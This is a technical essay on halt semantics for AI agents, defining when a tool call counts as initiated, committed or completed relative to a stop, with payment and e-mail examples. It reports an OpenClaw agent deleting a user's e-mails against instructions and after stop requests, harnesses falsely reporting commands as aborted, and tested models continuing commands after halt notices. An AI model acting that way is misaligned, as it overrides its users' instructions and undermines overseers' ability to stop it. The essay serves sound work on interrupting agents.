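# Halt semantics for AI agent actions: initiation, commit and completion

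## What a tool call does and what a halt is meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that its text can lead to a payment, an email or a changed row in a database. The model itself only produces text, and a program called the harness reads that text, sends off the actions it describes and returns the results. A tool call is the agent's request for a program or outside service to do something. An external system, such as a bank or mail provider, is a service or device that carries out such a request and that the operator (the person or firm running the agent) does not control.

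A halt is an order to the harness to end the agent's run. It means the model produces no further output, but its effect on tool calls the model has already produced is much less clear. When the halt arrives, one call may be waiting in a queue, another may be crossing the network, and a third may be a payment that a bank has accepted but won't make until tomorrow. Halt semantics are the rules that define what a halt does to such calls and what an operator can truthfully promise about them.

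### The path of one call

When an agent pays a firm's invoices, the harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. The model's output may be ordinary prose, or it may contain a structured block with the name of the payment tool, an account number and an amount. That block is still text, and *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, concludes that a halt should be imposed at the program that executes the model's output, since the output becomes an action only when it is executed, and revoking a credential or cutting a connection works there whatever the model writes.

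The harness does not have to execute what it receives. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of thirty design decisions in such programs, treats the model's reply as a request that a permission layer must approve, sometimes after asking a person. An approved call may then wait behind others. When its turn comes, the harness opens a connection to the bank and sends a request with the operator's credentials.

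From here on the operator's software only waits. The request crosses the network to the bank's servers and stays there while the bank's software checks the credentials, the balance and the payee. Then the bank records the payment or refuses it. The recorded payment is the effect, the change in an external system that the call was meant to produce. The bank's server sends a reply back across the network, and the harness matches it to the call and adds it to the conversation, so it becomes part of the model's input on the next pass of the loop.

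The agent loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes this as the point where the work is complete from the agent's perspective and control returns to the user. Outside the agent, the work may still be unfinished. For example, a payment can settle a day after the bank accepts it, and the loop Bolin describes has no step that waits for settlement.

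Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. These calls have usually finished by the time the reply reaches the operator's application, too late for a stop button there to prevent them. One model reply can also contain several calls, which the harness may run in parallel and which may finish out of order, so an agent's calls are rarely all at the same stage when a halt occurs.

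Three moments matter for a halt. Initiation is when the agent's side has issued the call. Commit is when the external system has made the change. Completion is when the consequences of that change have finished.

### Why the reply is only evidence

The arrival of the reply is a separate event from these moments. The reply, or acknowledgement, is a message about an effect, and the bank's ledger changes whether or not that message gets through. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1981) distinguishes between delivering a message and the receiver acting on it. Proof that a request reached the right computer does not prove that anything happened there. Only the application at the far end can provide that proof, and its reply can be lost like any other message.

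*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by AI agents, separates the outcome state *s*, the hidden fact of what the service did, from the response *o* that the agent observes. It calls two outcome states *s* and *s′* "observation-equivalent" for a response when the response is equally probable under both, P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*), and every check of the service before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. A timeout is equivalent in this sense under three states: the service never made the change, it made the change but the reply was lost, or the request is still on its way and the change is yet to come. The third state complicates a halt, because an operator can see a timeout, stop the agent, check the account, find no payment, and still find one there a minute later.

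An agent that treats a missing acknowledgement as a failure may repeat an action that has already succeeded. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, tested this by removing the acknowledgement after the change had gone through. Five of the workflows had neither a database constraint nor support for idempotency, which lets a receiver recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. On those five, simply retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials. On a workflow that altered a database, retrying produced no duplicates because the database's uniqueness rule blocked the second attempt.

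*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that checks the external state before allowing a retry. The wrapper reduced duplicates in every setting. But as *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* points out, such a check can only find an effect that is already visible, so it cannot rule out a later effect from a request still in transit.

An acknowledgement can also be false. When Joshi tested a self-built harness, a keyboard interrupt during a 30-second command immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect in all three runs. A command with a three-second limit was recorded as timed out and then also finished. Joshi tested only this harness, so the results don't show how often this happens in others. The false reports arose on the operator's own machine, with no bank or network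 involved, where a stop ought to be easiest to get right. For calls cut short by a crash, Joshi recommends a placeholder result with the accurate wording "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

### What people expect a stop to do

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts, deleted hundreds of e-mails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until told to, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to fit the model's context limit, and by Yue's account this step dropped her instruction to wait. She twice told the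 agent to stop, in different words, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported. The deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and "killed all the processes on the host".

A typed message is a halt only if the harness treats it as one. OpenClaw's help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases, including "please stop" and "halt", that abort a run when sent alone as a message. By default, any other message sent during a run only steers it, the next time the harness calls the model. The release notes for beta version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). Her orders probably entered the conversation as more text and never registered as a halt, though her published account is not enough to be certain.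 Killing the processes was cruder and surer because it left no harness to issue further calls, but it could not reverse the deletions already made.

Operators want an agent to change nothing more once a stop takes hold. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, states this expectation as a clause: "after the caller observes the stop, no further effect of the run lands". Khan derives it from the names of the controls, the vendors' documentation and the advice practitioners give each other, but adds that no vendor has promised it as a formal specification. People still rely on it when they give an agent access to mail and money. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and none met the full set of such expectations, which also covers approvals and timeouts. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that a high-risk system have a stop button or similar procedure that brings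 it to a halt "in a safe state", but, as Perez observes, it does not define a safe state.

A late stop does little harm when an agent is reading a file, but it matters more when the agent is writing to an external system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, explains that a payment, a message or a deletion often has no literal undo because the agent does not own the thing it has changed. The operator can ask for a refund, but a refund is a second transaction that leaves the first one in the history. As *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* puts it, "a refunded double charge was still charged". Operators also can't count on recovery tools to make up for a late stop, since only 27 of the 435 works that the survey coded offered any rollback mechanism. The stop therefore has to take hold before an irreversible write takes effect, so it matters which requests it can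 still reach.

### Five requests and one halt

Suppose an operator presses stop while the accounts agent is working, and the harness accepts the stop at 10:00:00.000. That acceptance is the halt point, and "after the halt" means after it. Five of the agent's requests are unfinished in some way.

| Request | Before the halt | At 10:00:00.000 | After the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment A | The model composes it | Waits in the harness's queue | Goes out only if the harness sends it |
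| Payment B | Leaves at 09:59:59.900 | Is crossing the network | Reaches the bank at 10:00:00.150; the bank accepts it at 10:00:00.200 |
| Payment C | The bank accepts it at 09:59:58 | Awaits settlement | Settles next morning |
| E-mail D | A mail service accepts it at 09:59:50 | Waits in the service's schedule | The service will send it at 10:30 and can drop it until then |
| Request E | Leaves at 09:59:57; the connection drops | Outcome unknown | The harness has no reply to go by |

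Payment A has not left the operator's side, so the harness can still withhold it. Whether it does depends on how it checks for a stop. Joshi notes that a harness that checks only once per step can let a tool start despite a stop, and that checking before every tool start prevents this.

The harness sends payment B a tenth of a second before the halt, too early for the halt to block it. The harness correctly issues nothing after the halt, but the bank still accepts the payment 200 milliseconds after the halt.

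The bank decided on Payment C two seconds before the halt, and the money moves the next day. Someone watching the agent will say that C was over before the halt, but the supplier may well consider it unfinished until the money arrives.

E-mail D differs from the previous case because the mail service can still drop the message by itself any time before 10:30, and the recipient has received nothing until then. The cases are similar in that an outside service accepted the request in time and the visible result comes later.

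The operator can say very little about Request E. The receiver may have acted on it before ten o'clock, may be about to act on it now, or may never act on it. The dropped connection looks the same in each case, so the harness can't tell which is true from the lack of a response alone.

The operator has told the firm's finance director that the agent causes no effects after a halt. Which of the five requests break that promise?

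## Initiation, when the agent has issued the call

Whether a request breaks the promise depends on which stage of the request must come before the halt. The earliest possible stage is initiation, when the agent's side has issued the call. This definition is ambiguous because a call passes through several steps between the model's output and the network, and engineers use "issued" for more than one of them.

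### From the model's text to the network

The harness parses payment A, gets any approval it needs and queues it. A worker, the part of the harness that carries out calls, then sends the request to the bank and may resend it if no reply arrives.

A call can be stopped at any of these steps. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding. One of these, Pi, runs no calls from a reply that hit its length limit, because a truncated call can still look valid. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime in which a call runs only after planning, a permission check and confirmation, and a user can cancel a single call or the whole turn.

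Published work uses "issued" both for writing a call and for sending it. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) uses it for writing. It describes agents that prepare tool calls before they have all of the user's information, and the model can change or remove calls it has already issued because they have not run yet. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on making agents faster, uses the word for sending the external call after the model has finished writing it. A halt that arrives while payment A is in the queue comes after issuing in the first sense and before it in the second.

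Some systems send a call before the model has written it. *ETA* (2026) describes software that predicts the next call and starts it while the model is still reasoning, so that the two delays overlap. SPORK does this only with read-only tools. *SPECMEM* (2026) also lets a tool run early if the system buffers its effects or if a later action can compensate for them, while irreversible calls wait until the model's output confirms them. Under this rule, the agent's software could make a change that the model never asked for, even if a later action can offset it, so the model's decision is a poor marker for initiation.

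### The last moment to withhold

Initiation is better defined as the last moment when components the operator controls could have withheld the request without outside help. That moment comes late for payment A.

| Step | Can the operator's side still withhold the payment alone? |
|---|---|
| The model finishes writing the call | Yes, the harness can ignore it |
| The harness parses the call | Yes |
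| A rule or a person approves it | Yes, approval does not oblige the harness to send it |
| The call waits in the queue | Yes, the harness can empty the queue |
| A worker picks it up | Yes, until the worker sends it |
| The request leaves the operator's last machine | No; this is initiation |
| The harness sends it again | It can withhold the retry, but not the first request |

If initiation were the moment the model finished writing the call, payment A would count as initiated before the halt. The harness could send it an hour later, and the operator could still claim that the agent had initiated nothing after the halt. Using the moment of approval or queueing has the same flaw, and it would also make the promise depend on how each harness is built, since some have no queue.

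In a simple setup, initiation happens when the harness sends the first bytes. But many firms route outgoing traffic through a proxy, a machine of their own that forwards requests. The operator can still drop a request waiting in the proxy, so in that case initiation happens when the request leaves the proxy.

In this definition, "could have" refers to what the operator's software was able to do, whether or not anyone programmed it to. If a harness never checks for a halt after approval, its calls don't count as initiated any earlier, and a call sent after the halt is a breach. "Unaided" excludes asking the bank to cancel, since the bank may refuse or receive the message too late.

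One drawback is that logs rarely record this exact moment. Joshi recommends logging a call with side effects before its tool starts, which is good practice for recovering from a crash. But a call logged just before ten o'clock may have been sent just after it.

### Batches and retries

When one model reply contains several calls, each has its own initiation. Suppose the reply contains three payment calls and the operator presses stop during the first. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, checks its limits before each request to the model, then runs every command in the reply in order without checking again. A stop check in the same place would let the second and third payments go out.

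Checking for a stop once per step, meaning once per model request, adds little overhead. But Joshi's invariant for every harness requires more frequent checks, because no tool may start and no model request may go out once the harness has accepted a stop. Strands Agents' *typescript v1.0.0 rc.3* (2026), the release notes for an agent-building toolkit, describes a check before each tool execution, while Agno, another toolkit, lets the current step complete so that operations "finish cleanly".

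More frequent checks do not help if the calls are sent at the same time. Mistral Vibe starts every call in a reply as a separate task, so three payments could be on the network within milliseconds. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding framework that runs a batch in parallel only if all its calls are reads. If the batch contains any writes, the framework runs all the calls in sequence and checks for an interrupt before each one. The sequence is meant to prevent conflicts between calls, but it also means that at most one write from the batch should be under way when a halt arrives.

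Even a check before every start leaves a small gap. A worker can check for a stop, find none, and send the payment a few milliseconds later, after the harness has accepted a stop. To close the gap, the harness has to treat the last check and the sending as one indivisible step, and accept a stop only before or after it. Such timing faults are hard to rule out by testing. Joshi repeated some of the stop tests thirty times to catch them, and one test still failed once in ten runs for a reason Joshi could not find.

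Retries need the same check. The connection for request E dropped at 09:59:57, and the harness's network library might send E again at 10:00:01 without involving the model. That would be a new initiation after the halt, because the operator's software could have held it back. An idempotency key doesn't change this, because it only prevents the receiver from acting twice. If the first copy never arrived, the retry causes the effect after the halt.

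Retries are also easy to overlook, because several layers of a program may each make their own. When Joshi simulated an overloaded model provider, the harness's main loop ran six rounds and a lower layer tried three times in each, so the harness sent 18 requests while its log recorded "after 3 attempts". These were requests to a model, but a payment library with the same structure could keep sending requests after the main loop had stopped. Joshi also warns that a harness may treat a stop during a retry wait as another failure.

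### Background jobs and sub-agents

An agent can start a job and move on while the job keeps running. According to Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts*, a background shell command in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, returns an identifier at once and keeps running while the agent takes new prompts. Sema Code moves a command into the background when it exceeds its time limit, whereas a simpler harness would kill it. If such a command is a script that pays invoices one by one, each payment has its own initiation. Any payment sent after ten o'clock breaks the promise, even if the agent started the script at nine.

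Joshi's catalogue allows background work to continue after a stop as long as the harness tells the model, and cautions against killing jobs from earlier turns. This is sensible for a long software test, where stopping would lose hours of work. But letting a job continue is incompatible with a promise of no initiation if the job can send payments, so an operator has to kill such jobs or openly exclude them from the promise.

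Killing the harness may not be enough either. OpenCode, another of the eleven harnesses, stores pending work in its message log so that it can resume after a restart. If payment A was waiting in a queue like that, the restarted harness could send it unless the stop was also recorded there. E-mail D is different because the mail service holds its schedule. Once the request left, before 09:59:50, the operator could no longer withhold D without the service's help.

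Control also determines how to treat a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts to handle part of a task. An operator that runs the sub-agent can withhold its calls, but only if the stop reaches it. In Sema Code, the main agent and all its sub-agents share one abort signal. In the version of Claude Code that Barbaste and colleagues read, each sub-agent had its own abort signal, and Anthropic documents a separate keyboard shortcut that kills all background sub-agents. In the toolkit described in CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, an urgent message cancels the current agent at a safe point but does not automatically cancel the agents nested under it. If a timeout is set and the cancellation escalates, the nested agents end too.

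If another firm runs the sub-agent, the tool call is the request that hands over the task, and initiation happens when the agent sends it. After that, the operator can only request cancellation. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, allows an operator to do this for one task at a time, but "success is not guaranteed", according to a comparison of stop controls in *Airlock* (2026).

### A command that is already running

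"No tool starts" is weaker than "no initiation" because a tool that is already running when the halt comes can still initiate an action. Suppose a shell script on the operator's own machine spends half a minute preparing a file and then uploads a payment order to the bank. If the halt comes four seconds in, the script has already started, but the order has not left and the operator can still prevent it by killing the script. If the script keeps running, initiation happens well after the halt, although no new tool has started.

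Joshi's interrupted command is an example of this. It finished its side effect after the harness had reported it aborted. The harness made no new model request after the interrupt, so that part of the invariant held while the work continued, and the harness then exited with a success code. Khan found similar late effects in widely used agent frameworks.

Killing the whole harness worked better. Joshi did this four seconds into a 30-second command, and the command ended too in all three trials. These were small tests of one harness with a scripted stand-in for the model, and other programs may behave differently. The remedy in Joshi's catalogue is to kill the process group, a set of related processes that the operating system can end together. This also ends programs that the command has started, unless they have moved to a group of their own.

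### Asking the model to stop

An operator could instead tell the model to stop and rely on it to make no more calls. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with agents checking a server's health. After an agent's first or second command, a halt notice appeared either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 further commands on average. They continued even in the 20 trials where the notice came as a message, though they acknowledged it every time. They never acknowledged it in the 20 trials where it came in the output.

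In a second experiment with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Munirathinam then added an interceptor to the harness that read every tool result and ended the loop when it found the notice. Across six models on a simulated task, the interceptor stopped the agent in all 120 trials, compared with 28 of 120 when the decision was left to the model. Several of these models are now old, so how often they stopped is weak evidence of how current models would behave. The interceptor's result should apply better to current models because it doesn't depend on the model's choice, though the interceptor can act only when a tool result comes back.

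Munirathinam counted an agent as stopped if it issued no further commands after the halt, so the experiments measure only initiation. The server commands were also read-only, so none could have changed an outside system after the halt. A score of 120 out of 120 is good evidence that a harness can prevent new calls, but the experiments did not test what happens to a call already in progress, such as a payment on the network.

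### Keeping the promise

To promise that it will initiate no action after the halt, an operator has to find every part of its own software that can send a request for the run, including retry code, sub-agents and queues on disk, and make each part check for a stop immediately before sending. Pending approval requests also have to expire, since Joshi lists a late click on "Allow" among the ways a step can run after a stop. If a program cannot check for a stop, as with most shell scripts, the harness has to kill it.

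The operator can do all of this without the bank's help. The definition guarantees that, because it counts only requests that the operator could have held back. But an operator can still break the promise, as Joshi's harness would have done if the interrupted command had ended in a payment. An auditor can also check the promise by examining only the operator's systems.

For the accounts agent, the promise covers payment A, and the operator breaks it if the harness sends A after 10:00:00.000. The promise does not cover requests that left earlier. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns users that an interruption "cannot recall an external action". Payment B, e-mail D and request E can therefore take effect after the halt without the operator breaking the promise. The finance director, who heard that the agent causes no effects after a halt, will find that the bank accepted B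 after the halt.

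## Commit, when the external system has made the change

Payment B troubles the finance director because the bank accepted it 200 milliseconds after the halt. That acceptance is the payment's commit, the point after which the system carrying out an action can no longer revoke it by itself. The operator loses the power to stop a request alone earlier, at initiation.

For payment B, the two moments are 300 milliseconds apart. The request takes 250 milliseconds to cross the network and spends the last 50 at the bank, which can still refuse it. Once the bank accepts the payment, the bank must carry it out.

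"Can" here means what the service's own rules and software allow. An engineer at the bank could presumably delete a row from the ledger, but if that counted, no payment would ever commit. "Revoke" means the action never takes effect, so a refund doesn't count. "By itself" rules out asking the supplier to return the money.

A commit also belongs to a particular effect, which the promise should name. When the mail service accepted e-mail D at 09:59:50, it added an entry to its schedule. That was a change in an external system, so the scheduling committed before the halt. But the finance director presumably cares about the sending, which had not committed by then and which the service can prevent until 10:30.

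### One word for several moments

Recent papers on agents use "commit" for different moments. Khan comes closest to the definition above, saying that an effect executes at "the commit point past which the tool cannot unilaterally revoke it". Khan's examples are the handoff of an e-mail for delivery and the request that captures a payment.

"Tool" is ambiguous here. If it means the function on the operator's machine that calls the bank, it loses control of payment B when the request leaves at 09:59:59.900. If it means the bank's service, the commit comes at 10:00:00.200. Khan's measurements don't show which reading is right, because the test tools recorded their effects in a log inside the same program, so there was no network delay between sending a request and carrying it out.

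*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime, the software that executes an agent's calls, which holds back outward actions until it has checked the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues define an effect as committed when it becomes durable or externally visible and the runtime can no longer roll it back automatically. For an external effect, they place this at dispatch to a service, user, network endpoint or API. Dispatch is a sensible boundary for such a runtime because it is the last point at which the runtime can refuse the action. But it fits payment B badly, because at the halt the runtime would already have dispatched B, while the bank had neither seen nor recorded it. Chen and colleagues also use "commit" for a whole task, when the runtime keeps the local changes and releases the external effects together.

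*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses "commit" to mean "final settlement", the runtime's decision that a group of effects may stand. This decision can come before or after the bank acts, depending on how the integrator has classified the call. The runtime holds back transfers and e-mails until it commits. It sends refundable purchases, and calls to payment interfaces that recognise repeated requests, at once and accepts them as final later. If payment B were sent at once, the runtime could commit only after the call had returned. The runtime might instead abort B's group because of the halt, and then B would never commit in this sense even though the bank had accepted it.

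| Commit is the moment when... | Payment B | E-mail D |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own function can no longer revoke the action | 09:59:59.900 | Before 09:59:50 |
| The runtime dispatches the request | 09:59:59.900 | Before 09:59:50 |
| The runtime settles the action, having held the call back | No later than 09:59:59.900 | Before 09:59:50 |
| The runtime settles the action, having sent the call at once | After the bank's reply, or never | Does not arise, since the runtime holds e-mails back |
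| The outside service can no longer revoke the action | 10:00:00.200 | 10:30 |

An operator may promise that nothing commits after the halt. Payment B and e-mail D are consistent with this promise if "commit" means dispatch, but they violate it if "commit" means the moment when the outside service can no longer revoke the action. Any guarantee that uses the word therefore has to specify which moment it means.

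The last row, the service's loss of control, is the most useful meaning of commit for a halt. Dispatch adds almost nothing to initiation, and settlement by the runtime is a decision on the operator's side that may come well before or after the bank acts. The service's loss of control matters to the people affected because, until then, a single party can still prevent the effect and a request to cancel has some chance of working. But the operator cannot observe this moment directly and has to know the service's rules to locate it.

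### The database commit

The word "commit" has a firmer meaning in databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where parties negotiate and then a signature or a handshake binds them. A database transaction is a group of changes that belong together, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. The database can abort a transaction before it commits, in which case none of its changes survive. Gray lists cancellation by an operator among the ordinary reasons for an abort. After the commit, only a further, compensating transaction can correct a mistake.

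A transaction can change thousands of records and still commit in a single step. In one design that Gray describes, every new value depends on one commit record, and all the values become valid when the database sets that record to "commit". The transaction can fail only before that step, and if it does, none of the new values become valid.

An agent's payment has no such record covering both sides. The harness can commit a log entry recording that it sent payment B, but that doesn't affect what the bank does. Even a commit in the service's own database may not commit the action. The mail service has presumably written e-mail D's schedule entry to disk, which makes the entry durable enough to survive a crash, but the service can still drop the message.

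Gray separates ordinary database changes, which the system can undo if a transaction aborts, from "real" actions, which it cannot undo. One of Gray's examples of a real action is a cash machine dispensing notes. An agent's payments and e-mails are more like dispensing cash than editing a database record.

### An instant between the call and the reply

A second older idea, about timing, comes from Herlihy and Wing's 1990 paper *Linearizability*, which studies data objects that several processes use at once. Each operation begins with a call and ends with a reply, and operations by different processes may overlap. An object is linearizable if every operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its call and its reply. Later textbooks call this instant the linearization point.

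Here *c* is that instant and *H* is the halt point. The call comes before *c* and the reply comes after it. So if the reply arrived before *H*, the effect also came before *H*, and if the call was sent after *H*, any effect comes after *H*. If the call was sent before *H* but the reply had not arrived by then, *c* may fall on either side of *H*. Payment B is in this position, because the harness's records show that it sent the request before the halt and received the reply after it.

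The formal definition of linearizability allows for unanswered calls. It starts from a history, a list of calls and replies in the order they occurred. The history is linearizable if one can add replies to some of the unanswered calls, discard the others, and put the remaining operations in a one-at-a-time order that obeys the object's rules. If one operation ended before another began, it must also come first in that order. An added reply represents a call that has already taken effect and a discarded call represents one that has not, and Request E could be either.

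The instant may not correspond to any fixed step in the program. Herlihy and Wing show this with a queue where adding an item takes two steps, reserving the next slot and then storing the item there. Suppose process A reserves slot 1 and pauses, while process B reserves slot 2, stores its item and finishes. A third process then looks for the oldest item. If A stores its item before the third process checks slot 1, A's item comes out first, so A's addition counts as earlier. If slot 1 is still empty when the third process checks it, the process takes B's item instead, and A's addition counts as later. The order is still undecided when B finishes, so no step can serve as the instant in every run.

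A bank that runs on many cooperating servers could have the same difficulty, and might record the time of a convenient nearby step as the acceptance time. The difference could matter for payment B, where the margin is 200 milliseconds, but hardly matters for payment C, which the bank accepted two seconds before the halt.

Linearizability fits e-mail D less well, because it places the effect before the reply. The mail service can confirm at 09:59:50 that it has accepted the message but not send it until 10:30, so a commit can come long after the reply that appeared to end the call. One could treat the operation as "schedule this message", which has taken effect by the time of the reply, but then the model leaves out the sending.

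### When an acceptance binds the receiver

Whether acceptance is a commit depends on what the receiver takes responsibility for when it accepts. Under SMTP, the protocol that carries mail from one server to the next, the sender transmits a message, marks its end and waits for a three-digit code. If the code begins with 2, the server has taken responsibility for delivering the message, retrying if necessary, and for telling the sender if delivery fails (Klensin, 2008, *SMTP*). If the code begins with 4 or 5, the server must not deliver the message, and responsibility stays with the sending side.

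For an ordinary mail server with no way to recall messages, this acceptance is the commit. The server may queue the message for hours while it retries, but must not lose it "for frivolous reasons", such as a later crash. Klensin acknowledges that servers do drop some mail without notice, and would restrict this to messages that are almost certainly fraudulent. An accepted message can also bounce because the mailbox does not exist. A commit means that the service can no longer withdraw the action on its own, but the action can still fail for other reasons.

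The service that holds e-mail D accepted it on different terms, since it can drop the message until 10:30. Two mail services could therefore return the same success code at the same moment when only one has committed to sending the message. The harness would need information about each service's terms to distinguish the two cases.

An SMTP sender can also learn of a commit too late. If the server accepts a message but is slow to confirm it, the sender may send it again, so Klensin requires servers to minimize this delay.

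On the web, an acceptance can mean much less. HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, includes the reply code 202 Accepted for a request that a server has accepted but not finished processing. *HTTP Semantics*, the standard edited by Fielding, defines the code, and WhereGoes' *202 Accepted* reproduces the definition, which describes the reply as "intentionally noncommittal". The server might act on the request later, perhaps in a daily batch, or it might reject it then. HTTP cannot send a second status code afterwards, so the reply ought to point to a page where the client can check progress.

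Suppose a bank returned 202 for a payment at 09:59:55. The harness would have an acknowledgement before the halt, but the payment might commit at midnight or not at all. A harness that logs every success code as "done" would wrongly log this payment as done. A halted harness may also have stopped checking the progress page, so the operator would have to check it or ask the bank.

### Holds, captures and scheduled messages

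Card payments often take two steps. In the first, authorisation, the bank that issued the card approves the purchase and places a hold on the money. In the second, capture, the merchant claims the money, sometimes days later when the goods ship. By Khan's definition, the payment commits at capture. It also does so by the definition used here, because the payment service can still release the hold until then. The hold has its own, earlier commit and is also a real effect, since the cardholder cannot spend that money in the meantime.

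If an agent authorised a payment before the 10:00 halt, the outcome depends on whether the agent or the service starts the capture. If the agent must make a second call to capture the money, the harness withholds that call and the payment does not commit. But some services can capture automatically. If the agent's original request told the service to capture at 10:05, the payment commits five minutes after the halt, even though the agent's side has sent nothing since.

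A reservation that expires unless someone confirms it is easier for an operator to deal with. Suppose the agent has asked an airline to hold a seat until 10:20. The hold committed when the airline granted it, so other customers cannot buy the seat for now, but the purchase has not committed. If the halt stops the agent from confirming, the hold expires and the purchase never happens. With automatic capture, the payment goes through unless someone intervenes. An operator choosing between two services for an agent should prefer the one that cancels the action unless someone confirms it.

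The travel example in *Atomix* includes a hotel reservation that the customer can cancel for a fee. The runtime makes this booking immediately and receives the hotel's real confirmation well before what Mohammadi and colleagues call the commit. By the definition used here, the booking has already committed if the hotel's terms do not let the hotel withdraw the room on its own. Cancelling later compensates for the booking, but the customer still pays the fee.

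Some services report whether a scheduled message, such as e-mail D, can still be withdrawn. *JMAP Mail* (Jenkins and Newman, 2019), a standard for how mail programs communicate with mail servers, defines a status field with the values "pending", "final" and "canceled". "Final" means that the server has relayed the message to at least one recipient and cannot recall it. A server that offers no way to unsend mail reports "final" from the start.

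"Pending" means only that cancelling may be possible. The standard lets a server leave the status at "pending" even after the message has gone, so an operator who reads it at 10:31 doesn't know whether D was sent. Trying to cancel tells the operator more, because it succeeds only if no recipient has received the message. Otherwise, the server can return a "cannotUnsend" error.

The attempt has to use the right command, though. Under the standard, deleting the stored copy of the message or the record of the submission does not cancel a future send. An operator cleaning up after a halt could delete both, see nothing left in the account, and still have the message go out at 10:30.

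### Many commits from one call, or none

The same mail standard lets a server report delivery separately for each recipient. If e-mail D has twenty recipients, the server might relay it to twelve of them and still be retrying the other eight. The status can become "final" after the first relay, so it marks the point after which the e-mail can no longer be fully withdrawn, though more commits may follow.

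A call with one initiation can have many commits, some before a halt and some after. Suppose an agent sends one request at 09:59:57 to delete 400 stored files, and the storage service permanently deletes 50 a second. By the halt at 10:00:00.000, 150 deletions have committed. The other 250 commit over the next five seconds unless the service accepts a cancellation. A log that records only whether the call took effect before the halt cannot represent this result.

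The service could instead delete all 400 files in a single transaction that commits at 10:00:05. A cancellation before then would save every file, whereas item-by-item deletion loses the first 150 whatever the operator does. Without a cancellation, all 400 deletions would commit after the halt. A single commit is still the better design for an operator that can cancel, because the whole action stays revocable for longer and there is no partial result to clean up.

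This only works when one system holds everything that must change. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a runtime cannot ensure that either all or none of the effects at several services happen. If the runtime releases two irreversible actions and the second fails after repeated attempts, it has to report a partial commit to the operator.

Some calls never commit. A bank can refuse a payment, a seat hold can expire, or a request can get lost on the way. Two copies of a request with the same idempotency key should together produce at most one commit.

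If the operator had promised the finance director that nothing would commit after the halt, payment B would break that promise at 10:00:00.200, and e-mail D would break it at 10:30 unless the mail service dropped the message first. Payment A cannot break it as long as the harness withholds the request. Whether request E breaks it depends on what happened at the receiver. Payment C does not break it because the bank accepted it at 09:59:58, although the supplier won't have the money until the next morning.

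## Completion, when the consequences have finished

Payment C breaks no promise about initiation or commit, but the supplier is still waiting for the money at the halt. Whether C is finished depends on which of at least three senses of "finished" is meant.

A programmer who calls an action complete usually means that the call has returned and the agent can move on. A provider means that its own process has reached a final state, such as "settled", "delivered" or "failed". An auditor may mean that everything the action set off has ended, including what other people and programs did because of it.

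| Request | The call returns | The provider reaches a final state | Everything it set off has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment A, if withheld | Never | Nothing to process | Nothing to end |
| Payment B | Soon after 10:00:00.200 | When it settles | No fixed time |
| Payment C | About 09:59:58 | Next morning | No fixed time |
| E-mail D | 09:59:50 | 10:30 or later, unless the service drops it first | No fixed time, if sent |
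| Request E | No reply arrives | Unknown | Unknown |

The return of the call is the easiest of these to log but the least informative. The provider's final state is more informative, but the operator has to get it from the provider.

### Why consequences have no general end

When payment C arrives the next morning, the supplier's accounting program marks the invoice as paid and releases a shipment. A warehouse worker packs the goods. Stock falls below a threshold, so a purchasing program orders more from a manufacturer. Nobody at the supplier or the manufacturer knows that an agent sent the payment or that an operator has since stopped the agent.

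The consequences of an effect form a chain that starts with the effect itself and includes whatever any program or person does because of an event already in the chain. The chain has ended only if no further event will ever join it. Stopping the agent doesn't end it sooner, because the agent does not produce the later events. The provider's final state, "settled", doesn't end it either, because that status triggers the supplier's program.

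A record can also prompt someone to act years later. An auditor might find payment C in an old ledger and open an inquiry. As long as somebody can read the record, nobody can be sure the consequences are over.

A promise of no consequences after the halt is therefore false for almost any agent that has acted. It could be true for an agent that wrote a temporary file and deleted it before the halt, if nothing had read the file. It might be false even if the bank refused the agent's only payment, because the refusal could trigger a fraud review the next day.

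One could end the chain at the first free decision by someone else, so that packing the goods would count as the warehouse worker's own act. This would shorten many chains, but they would still include the supplier's accounting program, which reacts automatically before anyone has decided anything. This rule also suits e-mail badly, because many e-mails are meant to get the reader to do something.

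### Drawing a boundary

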